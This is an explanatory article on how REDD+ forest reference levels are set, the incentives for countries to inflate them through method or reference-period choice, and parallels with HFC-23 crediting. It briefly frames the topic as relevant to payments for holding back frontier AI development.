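# Setting reference levels for avoided deforestation, the incentive to inflate them, and what follows for payments to hold back frontier AI

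## What is a forest reference level, and why does the payment depend on it?

A forest reference level is a figure, in tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, against which a country compares its forests' measured emissions. If the emissions fall below the level, the country can ask donors or carbon buyers to pay for the difference. The level stands in for what the forests would have emitted if no one had offered money, which nobody can observe. The country that hopes to be paid usually proposes the level. Anyone paying a company or a government to hold back frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day, would face the same problem, because they would need to estimate what the developer would otherwise have built. Countries and donors have nearly two decades of experience with this problem from forest payments.

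These payments are part of REDD+, a framework that governments negotiated under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) from 2007 onward. REDD stands for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation in developing countries; degradation means damage or thinning that leaves a forest standing. The plus sign adds conserving the carbon that forests hold, managing forests sustainably, and increasing their carbon stock, for instance by replanting. Trees store carbon, and clearing them returns much of it to the air. According to Climate Funds Update (2026), a tracker of public climate money, land-use change (mostly deforestation) causes 12–20% of global greenhouse gas emissions.

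A country takes part in REDD+ in three phases. It draws up a strategy and trains people, then carries out policies, and finally reports results for which it may receive payment. By the last phase it needs a national strategy, a forest monitoring system, a way of reporting on social and environmental safeguards, and a reference level.

Since 2008 multilateral funds have approved $5.1 billion for REDD+, and Norway accounts for 49% of the money pledged. Much of the funding went to preparation. The Green Climate Fund, the convention's main fund for developing countries, ran a pilot from 2017 to 2022 that set aside $500 million to pay for results at $5 a tonne. In November 2026 the UNFCCC's *REDD+ Web Platform* listed 67 countries that had submitted reference levels and 22 that were eligible for payment on reductions of 14.57 billion tonnes. Paying $5 a tonne for those reductions would cost about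 $73 billion, roughly fourteen times what the multilateral funds have approved for all REDD+ work, including preparation.

### From hectares to tonnes

Governments calculate their countries' forest emissions because no instrument measures them directly. For each forest type, they multiply the hectares lost (the activity data) by the emissions per hectare (the emission factor), then add up the results.

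The submission that Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Environment made in January 2026 shows the arithmetic. Interpreters looked at satellite images of 7,419 points on a regular grid across the country and found that forest had given way to another land use at 134 of them between 2017 and 2021. Scaled up to the whole country, that came to 1.68 million hectares, or 335,811 a year. The ministry estimated the carbon from a forest inventory in which field crews had measured trees on sample plots. The live trees on an average hectare of lowland rainforest held the equivalent of 285 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against 99 tonnes in the Guinea savanna and 20 in the dry savannas of the far north. Because of this difference, the trees on the 0.31 million hectares of rainforest that Nigeria lost held slightly more carbon than those on the 0.82 million hectares of Guinea savanna it lost (about 89 million tonnes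 of carbon dioxide against 81 million).

The ministry also counted dead wood and litter, subtracted the carbon in the crops or grass that replaced the forest, and added a small amount for degradation. The resulting emissions for the five years were 38.0, 65.1, 49.1, 52.4 and 87.2 million tonnes (Mt). The average, 58.4 Mt, became the proposed reference level. After an exchange with UN reviewers, Nigeria changed it to 58.6 Mt.

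Nigeria's previous level, from 2019, was 32.4 Mt. The UNFCCC's *Report on the technical assessment of the proposed forest reference level* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to a later reference period (the years whose data are used to set the level), a new method of estimating the cleared area, and the inclusion of degradation. Degradation adds only about a million tonnes, so nearly all of the 26 Mt increase must come from the first two changes. Nigeria may well have cleared forest faster in the later years, and the old method may also have missed some clearing, as the reviewers thought possible. But a country's level can evidently change by about 80% without anyone inventing a number.

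Once a level exists, the result for a year is simple:

result = reference level − measured emissions

The subtraction makes sense only if both numbers use the same methods and definition of forest. Otherwise a change of method will look like a change in the forest. According to the UN-REDD Programme's *Technical considerations for Forest Reference Emission Level and/or Forest Reference Level construction* (2015), a forest reference emission level (FREL) is commonly understood to cover only activities that reduce emissions, while a forest reference level (FRL) also covers activities that increase the carbon forests take up. The term "reference level" covers both.

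### Three meanings of "baseline"

Much of the confusion about reference levels comes from the word "baseline", which people use for at least three things. The economist Arild Angelsen separated them early on. Angelsen (2008), in *How do we set the reference levels for REDD payments?*, distinguished:

- the historical baseline, meaning the rate of emissions over some past period;
- the business-as-usual baseline, meaning what emissions would be in the coming years without REDD+;
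- the crediting baseline, meaning the level below which the country starts to earn money.

The historical rate has been recorded, though often poorly, while the business-as-usual path is a prediction. Past rates can be a misleading guide to that path. A country that has only begun to open up its forests may clear them faster than it did before, and one with little accessible forest left may slow down on its own. Nobody can check the prediction afterwards, because the payment and the policies have changed the outcome. For example, deforestation in Brazil fell sharply after 2004, and *A stepwise framework for developing REDD+ reference levels* (Herold, Angelsen and colleagues, 2012) cites the debate over how much of the fall to credit to good policy and how much to lower commodity prices and the economic crisis.

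The crediting level is largely a political decision. It may equal the business-as-usual path, but Angelsen gives reasons for setting it lower. Developing countries might contribute some of the reductions themselves. A stricter level would also put fewer cheap credits on carbon markets, where too many could push down the price and crowd out other ways of cutting emissions. And ordinary aid may already fund part of the work. There are also arguments for setting the level higher, such as giving the poorest countries easier terms. Herold and colleagues note that no UN decision recognises the distinction between the business-as-usual and crediting levels, because admitting it raises the possibility of less than full payment for results. In practice, one number often has to serve as both the forecast and the baseline for payment.

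### What the level does to the payment

Suppose a country has a reference level of 10 Mt a year, measures emissions of 8 Mt, and is paid $5 a tonne. Its result is the difference, 2 Mt, so it receives $10 million.

Now suppose that without the payment it would have emitted 8.5 Mt. Only 0.5 Mt of the 2 Mt result is then additional, meaning it would not have happened otherwise. The other 1.5 Mt are unearned credits, which the literature also calls "hot air". The payer has spent $10 million, so each additional tonne has cost $20, not $5. The outcome is worse if the buyer uses the credits as permission to emit 2 Mt more at home, because total emissions then rise by 1.5 Mt. Official documents record the reference level of 10 Mt and the actual emissions of 8 Mt, but not the 8.5 Mt that would have been emitted without the payment. They would look identical if that figure were 10 Mt.

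In symbols the payment is *p*(*R* − *d*), where *p* is the price per tonne, *R* the reference level and *d* the measured emissions. Write *B* for business-as-usual emissions and *C* for what the country spends or forgoes to bring them down from *B* to *d*. Its net gain is then

*p*(*R* − *d*) − *C* = *p*(*R* − *B*) + [*p*(*B* − *d*) − *C*].

The first term on the right is a pure transfer. It depends on the gap between the level and business as usual, and the country collects it even if it does nothing for its forests. The term in square brackets is the profit on real reductions, and it does not contain *R*. Raising *R* by one tonne therefore earns the country *p* without any change to its forests, while the reward for saving one more tonne of emissions stays at *p*. A government that considers only the money will protect forest until saving the next tonne would cost more than *p*, whether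 or not its level is inflated (that is, above the business-as-usual path, by intent, method or chance).

So the reference level determines how much money the country receives and whether it takes part at all. To see both effects in the example, suppose the cost of saving a tonne rises steadily from zero for the cheapest tonne to $5 for the last of the 0.5 Mt. Saving all 0.5 Mt then costs the country $1.25 million.

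| Reference level (Mt) | Emissions (Mt) | Payment ($ million) | Country's net gain ($ million) | Payer's cost per additional tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 8.75 | $20 |
| 9 | 8 | 5 | 3.75 | $10 |
| 8.5 (business as usual) | 8 | 2.5 | 1.25 | $5 |
| 8.3 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.25 | $3 |
| 8.2 | 8.5 (stays out) | 0 | 0 | no reduction |

The first four rows have the same outcome for the forest and differ only in the payment. In the last row, the country would receive $1 million for an effort that costs $1.25 million, so it declines and the 0.5 Mt are emitted.

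Even with a level exactly at business as usual, the country makes a profit in this example, because most of its reductions cost less than the $5 it gets for them. Angelsen calls this profit the REDD rent. Because of it, a payer can set the level somewhat below business as usual without losing the seller. If costs rise in a straight line, as here, the country still comes out ahead as long as less than half its reductions go unpaid. Empirical studies suggest a cost curve that starts flat and then steepens, in which case the country can come out ahead even with more than half unpaid. If the level is below the break-even point, the country would lose money by taking part, so the payer gets no reductions. A payer who cannot see *B* does not know which row of the table applies, and in a voluntary scheme the countries with generous levels are the most likely to sign up. Angelsen describes setting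 the level as a balance between the risk of hot air and the participation of forest countries.

The claim that *R* leaves effort unchanged assumes that today's emissions do not affect future reference levels and that the price per tonne stays fixed. A donor with a fixed budget could set a lower level and pay a higher price per tonne, which Herold and colleagues point out would strengthen the incentive to cut emissions. At a fixed price, the donor could spend the savings from a lower level on reductions elsewhere. An inflated level therefore does harm forests, because it uses up money that could have bought further reductions.

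The payer won't necessarily push the reference level down either, because a high level makes any policy look more successful. Herold and colleagues list donors, governments and project developers among those who may prefer a high one. Donor agencies, for example, have voters to satisfy. Herold and colleagues therefore recommend clear guidelines, expert judgement and independent verification.

Changing the reference level cut the value of Papua New Guinea's 2014–2016 results by about $28 million at the pilot's price. The Green Climate Fund's *FP273* (2025), the funding proposal for those results, contains two totals for the same forests and years. Papua New Guinea had first used a trend line, assessed by UN experts in 2017, that rose from 43.4 Mt in 2014 to 46.7 Mt in 2016. Against that line its results came to 22.8 Mt. The fund's rules did not accept this kind of projection because it exceeded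 the historical average by too much. For the application, the country instead used a flat 42.2 Mt, which was its 2009–2013 average plus a small allowance for growing pressure on the forest, and the results came to 17.1 Mt. Neither total shows how much Papua New Guinea would have emitted without REDD+.

### What the UN decisions ask of a level

Two decisions by the UNFCCC's member governments set the basic terms for reference levels, and both cover them briefly. The UNFCCC's *Decision booklet REDD+* (2016) reprints both decisions. Decision 4/CP.15, from the 2009 Copenhagen conference, gives reference levels a single paragraph, which says developing countries should set them "transparently taking into account historic data, and adjust for national circumstances". The last phrase lets a country argue that its past deforestation is a poor guide to how much forest it will lose in future.

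Decision 12/CP.17, from Durban in 2011, defines the levels as benchmarks for assessing a country's performance. It requires tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per year as the unit, so a country cannot express its level in hectares. The level has to be consistent with the country's national greenhouse gas inventory. Countries should submit their data, methods and definition of forest in enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct the figure. They should give reasons for leaving out any activity or store of carbon, and should not leave out significant ones. If they adjust for national circumstances, the decision invites them to explain how. They may start with part of their territory and rough data, and improve the level in steps.

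The preamble to the Durban decision calls for rules flexible enough to fit national circumstances, "while pursuing environmental integrity and avoiding perverse incentives". The operative paragraphs favour flexibility. They do not fix the length of the reference period, specify which circumstances justify an adjustment, cap the adjustment's size, or require the level to match the business-as-usual path. Countries submit their levels voluntarily and UN experts assess them, but any stricter limit has to come from the payer, as it did when Papua New Guinea applied to the Green Climate Fund.

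## How do historical averages, projected trends and models compare as ways to set the level?

The UN decisions prescribe no method, so each country chooses its own. It can average its past emissions, carry their trend forward, or build a model of what causes clearing. By September 2020, 50 countries had submitted 60 reference levels, 80% of which rested on historical averages, according to a count by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that IISD, a policy institute, summarised. Averages are also the norm in programmes that pay for results across whole countries or provinces, as Gamarra, Yanai and Neeff note in *Quantifying Period-Selection Uncertainty in EO-Derived Deforestation Baselines for Carbon Accounting*.

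### The average of past years

Under the historical-average method, a government takes its mean annual emissions over the reference period and applies that figure to every year of the crediting period (the later years in which it measures results). This assumes that pressure on the forest will stay about the same. If emissions were already rising, the average will be lower than the business-as-usual path, and some real reductions will go unpaid. If they were falling, the average will be too high, and the country will earn credits for a decline that was already under way.

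Brazil's Amazon Fund, which Norway supports, uses a ten-year average of deforestation and recalculates it every five years. In *REDD has never been easy*, Verra, which certifies carbon credits, describes a similar rule for the projects it now accepts, under which the average deforestation rate of the past ten years is expected to hold for the next six. Both schemes use the average as a forecast. *Reference Levels* (Chagas, Costenbader and colleagues, 2013) found that most forest carbon standards define the level as a projection of business as usual.

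Averaging is useful mainly because it smooths out good and bad years. Griscom, Shoch and colleagues (2009), in *Implications of REDD baseline methods for different country circumstances*, measured how much deforestation varied in nine states of the Brazilian Amazon between 1991 and 2005. In a typical five-year period, the worst year had 1.68 times the period's average deforestation and the mildest had 0.60 times. Five-year averages varied less, but the highest and lowest still differed from the fifteen-year average by 17–29%. A state that changed nothing could therefore have deforestation a fifth above or below its reference level. Whole countries probably vary less than single states.

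### The trend carried forward

With the second method, the government fits a straight line to its past emissions and extends it:

level in year *t* = *a* + *b* × *t*

Here *b* is the yearly change and *a* sets the height of the line. The usual way to find both is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total squared distance from the data. A government that extends this line assumes that whatever changed its emissions in the past will keep changing them at the same rate.

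In the first of two invented countries, emissions rose by 0.4 Mt a year over ten years, from 8.2 to 11.8 Mt. In the second, they fell by the same amount each year, from 11.8 to 8.2 Mt. Each country needs a reference level for the next five years.

| Past ten years | Average level (Mt) | Trend level in year 11 (Mt) | Trend level in year 15 (Mt) | Trend level, mean of years 11–15 (Mt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
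| Rising, 8.2 to 11.8 | 10.0 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 13.0 |
| Falling, 11.8 to 8.2 | 10.0 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 7.0 |

The average is the same for both, because it ignores the order of the years.

Suppose neither country does anything new for its forests. If the old trends continue, the trend line gives the right level for both. The historical average sets the first country's level 3 Mt a year too low, so that country could cut its emissions by 2 Mt a year and still earn nothing. The second country collects credits for 3 Mt a year that it did nothing to save, worth $75 million over five years at $5 a tonne.

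If emissions level off at their year-10 values, the trend is 1.2 Mt too high for the first country and 1.2 Mt too low for the second. The average is off by 1.8 Mt in each case, so the trend is still closer. The average is closer only if emissions fall below 11.5 Mt in the first country or rise above 8.5 Mt in the second.

A trend line is also much more sensitive to a single unusual year. Imagine a third country that emitted 10 Mt in each of nine years and 15 Mt in the tenth, because of a severe fire season. The fire raises the ten-year average from 10 to 10.5 Mt. It also tilts the trend line upward, so the line's mean for the next five years is about 12.5 Mt, an increase five times as large. A straight-line trend also cannot continue for long. The falling line in the table drops below zero in year 31, and the rising one would eventually exceed anything the remaining forest could emit.

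### Papua New Guinea's two levels

Papua New Guinea calculated its level both ways. According to PNG REDD+'s *First Forest Reference Level (FRL1) 2014-2018*, its emissions from deforestation and degradation, together with a small allowance for regrowth, climbed steeply between 2001 and 2013. The government fitted this line to them:

annual emissions in tonnes = 1,642,446 × year − 3,265,040,780

The formula gives 42.8 Mt for 2014 and 49.4 Mt for 2018. The figures in the country's later application to the Green Climate Fund are about 0.6 Mt higher, with the same slope. The line fits the thirteen years of data closely, accounting for 84% of the variation, but this shows only that emissions had grown steadily up to 2013.

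The flat 42.2 Mt that the country used for the Green Climate Fund came from the last five years of the same data. Emissions in those years averaged 39.2 Mt, and the government added 3.0 Mt, the smaller of two adjustments that the fund's rules allowed. The flat level and the trend nearly coincide in 2014, but by 2018 the trend is 7.2 Mt higher. Averaging the whole of 2001–2013 would have given only about 31 Mt before any adjustment. This figure can be calculated from the trend formula because a least-squares line passes through the average of its data.

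The results that Papua New Guinea reported for 2014–2016 imply measured emissions of roughly 37 Mt a year, below both levels and even the unadjusted average. Either its policies worked quickly or the growth had stopped for other reasons.

When Papua New Guinea defended its rising line in 2017, it said that a few countries had projected an increase but "no country has yet projected a decreasing trend". It also acknowledged that an average may overstate business as usual where emissions are falling. The claim about other countries may be out of date, because more have submitted levels since, and the 20% of levels not based on averages could include one that projects a fall.

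One would expect this pattern when countries choose their own method. In the invented example, the country with rising emissions gains 3 Mt a year by choosing the trend, and the country with falling emissions gains the same amount by choosing the average. If every country had to use an average, some levels would be too high and others too low. When countries can choose, levels tend to be too high, even if no country falsifies its data.

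### Models of what causes clearing

A model bases the level on what makes people clear forest and how that is expected to change, rather than on how much the country cleared in the past. The simplest kind is a regression, which estimates how strongly deforestation in different places has been associated with factors such as population, income and roads. The forecaster then enters expected future values of those factors to project deforestation. Herold and colleagues report regressions of this kind for provinces or similar areas in Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam, three countries with good data.

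Past deforestation was a good predictor of later deforestation in Vietnam, Brazil and Indonesia, but places with high rates did not stay as far above the rest as a simple average would suggest. With other factors equal, a province with 1% more past deforestation than another had 0.57% more later deforestation in Vietnam, 0.51% in Brazil and 0.21% in Indonesia. At those rates, an area with four times as much past deforestation as another would later have only about twice as much in Brazil and about a third more in Indonesia. A historical average is therefore likely to be too high for areas with unusually heavy recent clearing and too low for those with unusually little.

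Roads, an expected driver of deforestation, had no significant effect beyond what past deforestation already captured, perhaps because earlier roads had already led to clearing. Economic growth was associated with faster deforestation in Indonesia, while in Brazil faster population growth was associated with slower deforestation. A forecaster who applied one country's relationships to another could get the direction of an effect wrong.

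Simulation models are more elaborate. Huettner, Leemans and colleagues (2009), in *A comparison of baseline methodologies for 'Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and Degradation'*, describe one called CLUE-S. Its users start with maps of past land use and identify the physical and human factors that best explain where forest gave way to farms. They then simulate future land use under a chosen scenario and multiply the area of forest lost by its carbon content, which gives them a map as well as a total. But some models of this type predict only where clearing will happen, so the user has to get the total area from elsewhere, often from the historical rate. When the historical rate is used, the model's national level depends on the past as much as an average does.

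Models can err in either direction, depending on their inputs. The level will be too high if the forecaster expects a road that nobody builds or high crop prices that then collapse, and too low if an unforeseen boom brings in loggers and ranchers.

### The forest transition

Forecasters can also use a country's stage in the *forest transition*, a pattern that researchers derived mostly from the history of the United States and Europe. A country starts with abundant forest and little clearing. Clearing speeds up as the country develops, then slows, and eventually forest area grows again as trees return to abandoned land. If tropical countries follow the same path, a government can raise its historical average early in the transition, or lower it late, without building a full model.

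Griscom and colleagues examined whether tropical countries fit the pattern. They grouped 56 countries by how much of their original forest remained and how fast they were losing it, then compared deforestation rates in the 1990s with those in 2001–2005. The results matched the middle of the curve fairly well. Rates tended to rise in countries with 50–95% of their forest left and to fall in those with 35–50%. Almost no country combined little remaining forest with rapid loss.

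Countries at the two ends did not fit the expected pattern. In those with more than 85% of their forest and very low deforestation, the rate had fallen slightly when it was expected to start rising. In those with little forest left, losses were increasing. Griscom and colleagues warned against assuming that deforestation will speed up in heavily forested countries. The data covered only fifteen years, and many countries had reported weak figures to FAO, so a slow acceleration could have gone undetected. But the Congo Basin gave similar grounds for caution. Forecasters had expected deforestation to accelerate there, and *REDD Reference Levels and Drivers of Deforestation in Congo Basin Countries*, from PROFOR, a forest programme based at the World Bank, has a section on why their scenarios had not yet come true.

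The regressions by Herold and colleagues offer mixed support for the theory, under which areas with more forest should lose it faster. A 1% larger forest area was associated with 0.35% more deforestation in Indonesia, but only 0.06% more in Brazil and 0.03% more in Vietnam. Vietnam's forest area was already growing again, so the weak effect there is consistent with the theory.

Even if the transition is an unreliable forecast, heavily forested countries may have no reason to take part unless they are given more than their historical average. Busch, Strassburg and colleagues (2009), in *Comparing REDD mechanism design options with an open source economic model*, estimated the consequences with a spreadsheet model of 79 countries. In the model, farmers and loggers everywhere supply a single world market from newly cleared land. Payments of $5 a tonne reduce clearing in the countries that join,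 which makes farm products scarcer and raises their price. Clearing then becomes more profitable in the countries that stay out, an effect economists call leakage.

When every country's level equalled its historical rate, leakage cancelled 42% of the potential reduction in deforestation. Countries with historically low deforestation had little to sell, and their emissions rose fivefold. Designs that gave them a higher level or paid them for standing forest did better. Still, all six payment designs reduced total emissions by 58% to 76%, and a cap-and-trade system that no government had proposed did best. Busch and colleagues concluded that having a payment scheme mattered far more than its design.

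We can learn little about forecasting from that conclusion, because Busch and colleagues took business as usual to be each country's actual rate in 2000–2005, which made the historical level correct by assumption. Their results concern which countries join and where clearing moves once the level is known. They also had to guess how strongly demand responds to price, and they cited evidence that the response may be weaker than their default, which would make leakage worse.

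### Which method predicts best?

The early comparisons were poorly suited to answering this question. Huettner and colleagues scored four methods from 1 to 5 on 17 criteria, ranging from accuracy to ease of understanding. Two were historical averages, one using FAO statistics and the other satellite images. The third, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also used satellite images but credited low-deforestation countries against half the global average rate. The fourth was the land-use model CLUE-S. Of the 74 officials and scientists approached, 24 rated how much each criterion mattered, and the team used these ratings to weight the scores.

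| Method | Predicting business as usual (1–5) | Accuracy when checked against data (1–5) | Clarity to policymakers (1–5) | Low data needs and cost (1–5) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, FAO statistics | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 297.3 |
| Average, satellite images | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 334.7 |
| Joint Research Centre | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 372.7 |
| CLUE-S model | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 381.1 |

The model ranked first, but taking one point off one of its scores would remove most or all of its lead over the Joint Research Centre method. Huettner and colleagues assigned the scores using their own judgement, drawing on published case studies and a few hypothetical ones. They did not run the four methods on the same countries and compare the errors. The table therefore mainly shows why experts might expect a model to do better and why officials might prefer an average.

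Griscom and colleagues used reported emissions to calculate how many credits countries would have earned under each of seven proposed rules and under a simple average. They assumed that payments had started in 2000, that countries had set their levels from 1990–2000 data, and that every country had then emitted 10% less than it reported for 2000–2005.

The simple average came close overall, because total emissions in 2000–2005 were only 2.5% higher than in the 1990s. But if countries cut emissions by 10%, a level that is 2.5% too low eliminates about a quarter of their credits. Errors for different groups of countries also partly offset each other in the total. The average gave too many credits to two of the five groups, whose emissions had already been falling, and too few to the other three.

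Three of the proposals came within 10% of the simple average's total. Others issued far more credits than there were reductions. One, which gave partial credit even for emissions somewhat above the historical average, issued about twice as many. Another, from the Terrestrial Carbon Group, treated a large share of the standing forest as open to future clearing and issued ten times as many. Its designers meant credits to match reductions over the long term, but a buyer in the first five years would have paid mostly for reductions that had not yet happened. Griscom and colleagues preferred rules that stay close to historical emissions.

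*Uncertainties in deforestation emission baseline methodologies and implications for carbon markets* (Teo, Tan and colleagues, 2023) later provided the most direct test of accuracy. It reviewed 55 national submissions and 34 forest carbon projects to identify the methods and data in use, then applied about four billion combinations of them to 2,794 countries, states and provinces. The projection methods were the historical average, a straight-line trend, a curved trend, and four sets of regressions with up to twelve physical and economic drivers. In the median jurisdiction, the standard deviation of the resulting baselines was 171% of their mean. The choice of projection method contributed more to this spread than the choice of forest map or carbon data.

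Teo and colleagues measured accuracy by using data from one period to predict deforestation in the next period of equal length, then comparing the predictions with satellite records. The typical error was 78% of the actual rate in the median jurisdiction, and between 55% and 356% in nine jurisdictions out of ten. Regressions that included drivers of deforestation had significantly smaller errors than historical averages and time trends. Fitting a separate regression for each region of the world did not significantly reduce the errors further.

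In this test, models that included drivers of deforestation predicted better than simple averages, but the best ones were fairly plain regressions. Teo and colleagues did not test elaborate simulations such as CLUE-S, and Herold and colleagues had cautioned that complex modelling can multiply errors where data are poor. Few of the projects and countries that Teo and colleagues reviewed used regressions with drivers.

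Many of the places in the test were also single provinces, and baselines for smaller forests tended to be less stable. National averages might therefore be more accurate, but Gamarra and colleagues (2026) found large errors in those too. They compared past and later deforestation rates in 71 tropical countries between 1990 and 2025, trying every combination of period lengths. Even with the best combination, which used a twelve-year reference period, the two rates differed by 51% on average. An error that large can easily exceed the reduction a country hopes to be paid for.

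Averages have done better in some places. *Fewer credits, more credibility*, a thesis from Bangor University, applied Verra's newer rule, which uses a ten-year average, to past projects in Colombia. The resulting forecasts of avoided deforestation came close to independent estimates that researchers made afterwards by comparing project forests with similar land elsewhere. Such agreement depends on the past remaining a fair guide, because an average cannot reflect a change that is absent from the historical data.

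When the party being paid also supplies the inputs, how easily a method can be manipulated matters as well as its accuracy. Huettner and colleagues point out that a government could raise a model's forecast by leaving out a national park it plans to create, or by including a dense road network it may never build. An outsider can check past clearing on satellite images but can't check a road plan the same way. Griscom and colleagues likewise argue that each input other than actual emissions creates another opportunity to manipulate the level. They suggest keeping the historical average and recalculating it after each crediting period, so that it follows slow changes without a forecast. The drawback is that a country that reduces its emissions now will face a lower level later.

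## How can the reference period be chosen, or filled with extra clearing, to raise the level?

A historical average leaves a government fewer inputs to adjust than a model does, but someone still has to decide which years to average. In Nigeria's annual estimates for 2017 to 2021, the first four years average 51.2 Mt and the last four 63.5 Mt, so moving a four-year reference period one year later would raise the level by 24%. At $5 a tonne, the difference would be worth about $308 million over a five-year crediting period. Nigeria averaged all five years, but any government that has its annual figures can work out what each choice of years would earn before it proposes one.

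### How much the choice of years matters

Gamarra, Yanai and Neeff (2026) measured this sensitivity across 71 tropical countries in *Optimal durations of reference and crediting periods for estimating emission reductions*. They used European Commission satellite maps that show how much tropical moist forest each country lost each year from 1990 to 2025. They compared the average yearly clearing in a reference period with the average in the crediting period immediately after it, then moved both periods forward one year at a time and repeated the comparison until they reached the end of the record. Two consecutive five-year periods fit into the 36 years in 27 positions.

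For each country and each pair of lengths they calculated

discrepancy = Σ |*D*c − *D*r| / Σ *D*r

where *D*r is the average yearly clearing in the reference period, *D*c is the average in the crediting period, and the sums run over all positions. The vertical bars mean that a rise and a fall of the same size count equally. Take a country that cleared 10, 14, 12, 20, 16 and 18 thousand hectares in six successive years, with both periods two years long. The pair fits in three positions. The reference averages are 12, 13 and 16, and the crediting averages are 16, 18 and 17. The gaps of 4, 5 and 1 add up to 10, the reference averages add up to 41, and the discrepancy is 24%.

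Real countries did worse. The table gives the average over all 71.

| Reference period | Crediting period | Average discrepancy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 7 years | 51% (the lowest) | 45–56% |
| 10 years | 5 years | 56% | 51–61% |
| 5 years | 5 years | 69% | 64–75% |

Short reference periods work poorly because clearing varies from year to year, for example because of fires or changes in local policy. Where clearing has a trend, very long periods also work poorly, because the oldest years no longer resemble the present. A statistical test found an upward trend in 6 countries, a downward trend in 21 and none in the other 44. A 16-year reference period and a 20-year crediting period worked best for countries without a trend, while three years for both worked best for countries with one. But with a five-year crediting period, giving each group its own reference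 period only lowered the average discrepancy from 52% to 50%.

Choosing the best lengths for each country separately brought the average gap down to 11%. The chosen periods ran from 1 to 34 years, and some rested on only a few positions in the record. They were chosen in hindsight to make the gap as small as possible. A government with the same freedom could pick the years that made its apparent reduction largest, which is a reason for a standard to prescribe one length for every country.

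Most programmes that report to the UNFCCC claim reductions of 10–40% below their reference levels. Gamarra and colleagues point out that a discrepancy of about 50% is similar in size to these reductions or larger. A country's reported 20% reduction may result from its efforts, but clearing often changes by that much from one period to the next even without them.

The 51% measures the size of the discrepancies but not their direction, so it doesn't show how inflated reference levels are. If clearing rose by half in one country and fell by half in another, both would have a discrepancy of 50%, although the reference level would be too low in the first and too high in the second. Some of the falls also reflect successful forest policy, which the study did not try to separate from other causes. Errors in the maps may account for some of the year-to-year variation.

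Even if errors in reference levels cancel out on average, their effects on payments do not, because a country whose level is too high collects unearned credits while one whose level is too low owes nothing. Schneider, Lauer and colleagues (2025), of the German research institute Oeko-Institut, make this argument in *Inputs to the draft ART TREES 3.0 standard*, their comments on a proposed set of crediting rules. A payer can therefore buy many unearned credits even if no government chooses its reference years to raise its level.

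### Clearing early

A government could also change what happened in the reference period. Suppose that in one of its *n* years, people clear *x* hectares more than they otherwise would. The average rises by *x*/*n* hectares a year. Over a crediting period of *m* years, the country then receives credit for

*m* × *x*/*n*

hectares that it did not save. When both periods last five years, this equals *x*, so every extra hectare cleared before the scheme earns credit for one hectare after it. With a ten-year reference period and a five-year crediting period, the credit is half of *x*.

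Clearing an average hectare of Nigeria's lowland rainforest early would bring in about $1,425 under the five-year rule and about $710 under the ten-year rule, at 285 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare and $5 a tonne. That is on top of the value of the timber and the land. The money would arrive several years later, and only if the country's measured emissions were below its reference level.

The gain is larger if people clear sooner what they would have cleared anyway. Moving *x* hectares of clearing from the crediting period into the reference period raises the level as before, and it also lowers the clearing measured in the crediting period by *x*. The country gets credit for *x* + *m* × *x*/*n* hectares, which is twice *x* under the five-year rule and one and a half times *x* under the ten-year rule. Over the two periods, it loses as much forest as it would have without the scheme.

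A government could usually raise its reference level without clearing forest itself, by postponing a national park or a crackdown on illegal logging until the reference period had ended. In the meantime, landowners would do the extra clearing.

The same arithmetic works against a country that clears less forest once a payer recalculates the level from recent years, as Griscom and colleagues proposed. Suppose a country saves *x* hectares in one year of a five-year crediting period, earns credit for them, and then returns to its usual rate. If those five years become the next reference period, the next level falls by *x*/5 a year. Over the following five years the country loses credit for *x* hectares, so it gains only the interest on the earlier payment. At an interest rate of 5%, money due in five years is worth about 78% of money today, so at a price of $5 a tonne the country keeps roughly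 $1.08.

A ten-year reference period spreads this loss out without reducing it. The good year counts towards two successive levels, and the country loses half of *x* each time. Renewal also weakens the protection that a long reference period gives against early clearing. An extra hectare cleared in the five years before a scheme starts also counts towards two levels, so the country gets the second half of the reward at the first renewal.

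A lasting cut in clearing earns a country somewhat more than a single good year. The country keeps what it earned in the first crediting period, but it earns nothing for holding clearing down once the reference level has fallen to match. If the payer charges nothing for exceeding the level and lets it rise again afterwards, a country could earn more by alternating five years of heavy clearing with five years of restraint than by constant restraint. The rules that Schneider and colleagues reviewed prevent this by not letting a level rise at renewal unless the country adds new activities or stores of carbon to its accounts.

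All this concerns what a government could gain. Gamarra and colleagues warn against opportunistic choices of period, but they name no country where anyone cleared forest to raise a reference level. Such a case would be hard to prove, because a cleared hectare looks the same in a satellite image whatever the motive, and prices, roads or weather could also explain the clearing. The best evidence that sellers of credits respond to this kind of incentive comes from chemical plants, which record their output and their waste.

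### Refrigerant plants and their waste gas

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a UN scheme that let rich countries buy credits from projects in developing ones, factories could earn 11,700 credits for each tonne of HFC-23 they captured and burned. A factory that produced three tonnes of HFC-23 with every hundred tonnes of refrigerant earned about 350 credits per tonne of refrigerant, worth €3,500 at €10 a credit. The credits were usually worth more than the cost of making the refrigerant.

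According to *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016), regulators set each plant's baseline by multiplying its highest yearly refrigerant output in a few baseline years by its lowest waste ratio in those years, or by 3% if that was lower. Using the lowest ratio was cautious, but using the highest output let a plant raise its baseline with a single busy year. Regulators announced the programme in 2003 and counted production through 2004, so for at least a year, managers knew that making more refrigerant would earn them more credits later.

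Some plants raised their output in those years, though demand for the refrigerant was growing too. Munnings and colleagues modelled how many credits 12 plants in China and Mexico would have received for 2006–2013 under different baselines. Baselines built from the production the plants reported gave 9–14% more credits than if production had followed forecasts from 2002 onward. Some of that excess may be ordinary growth that the forecasts missed.

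The plants' behaviour after they began receiving credits is easier to interpret. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. The CDM's rules also appeared to determine how much refrigerant the plants made.

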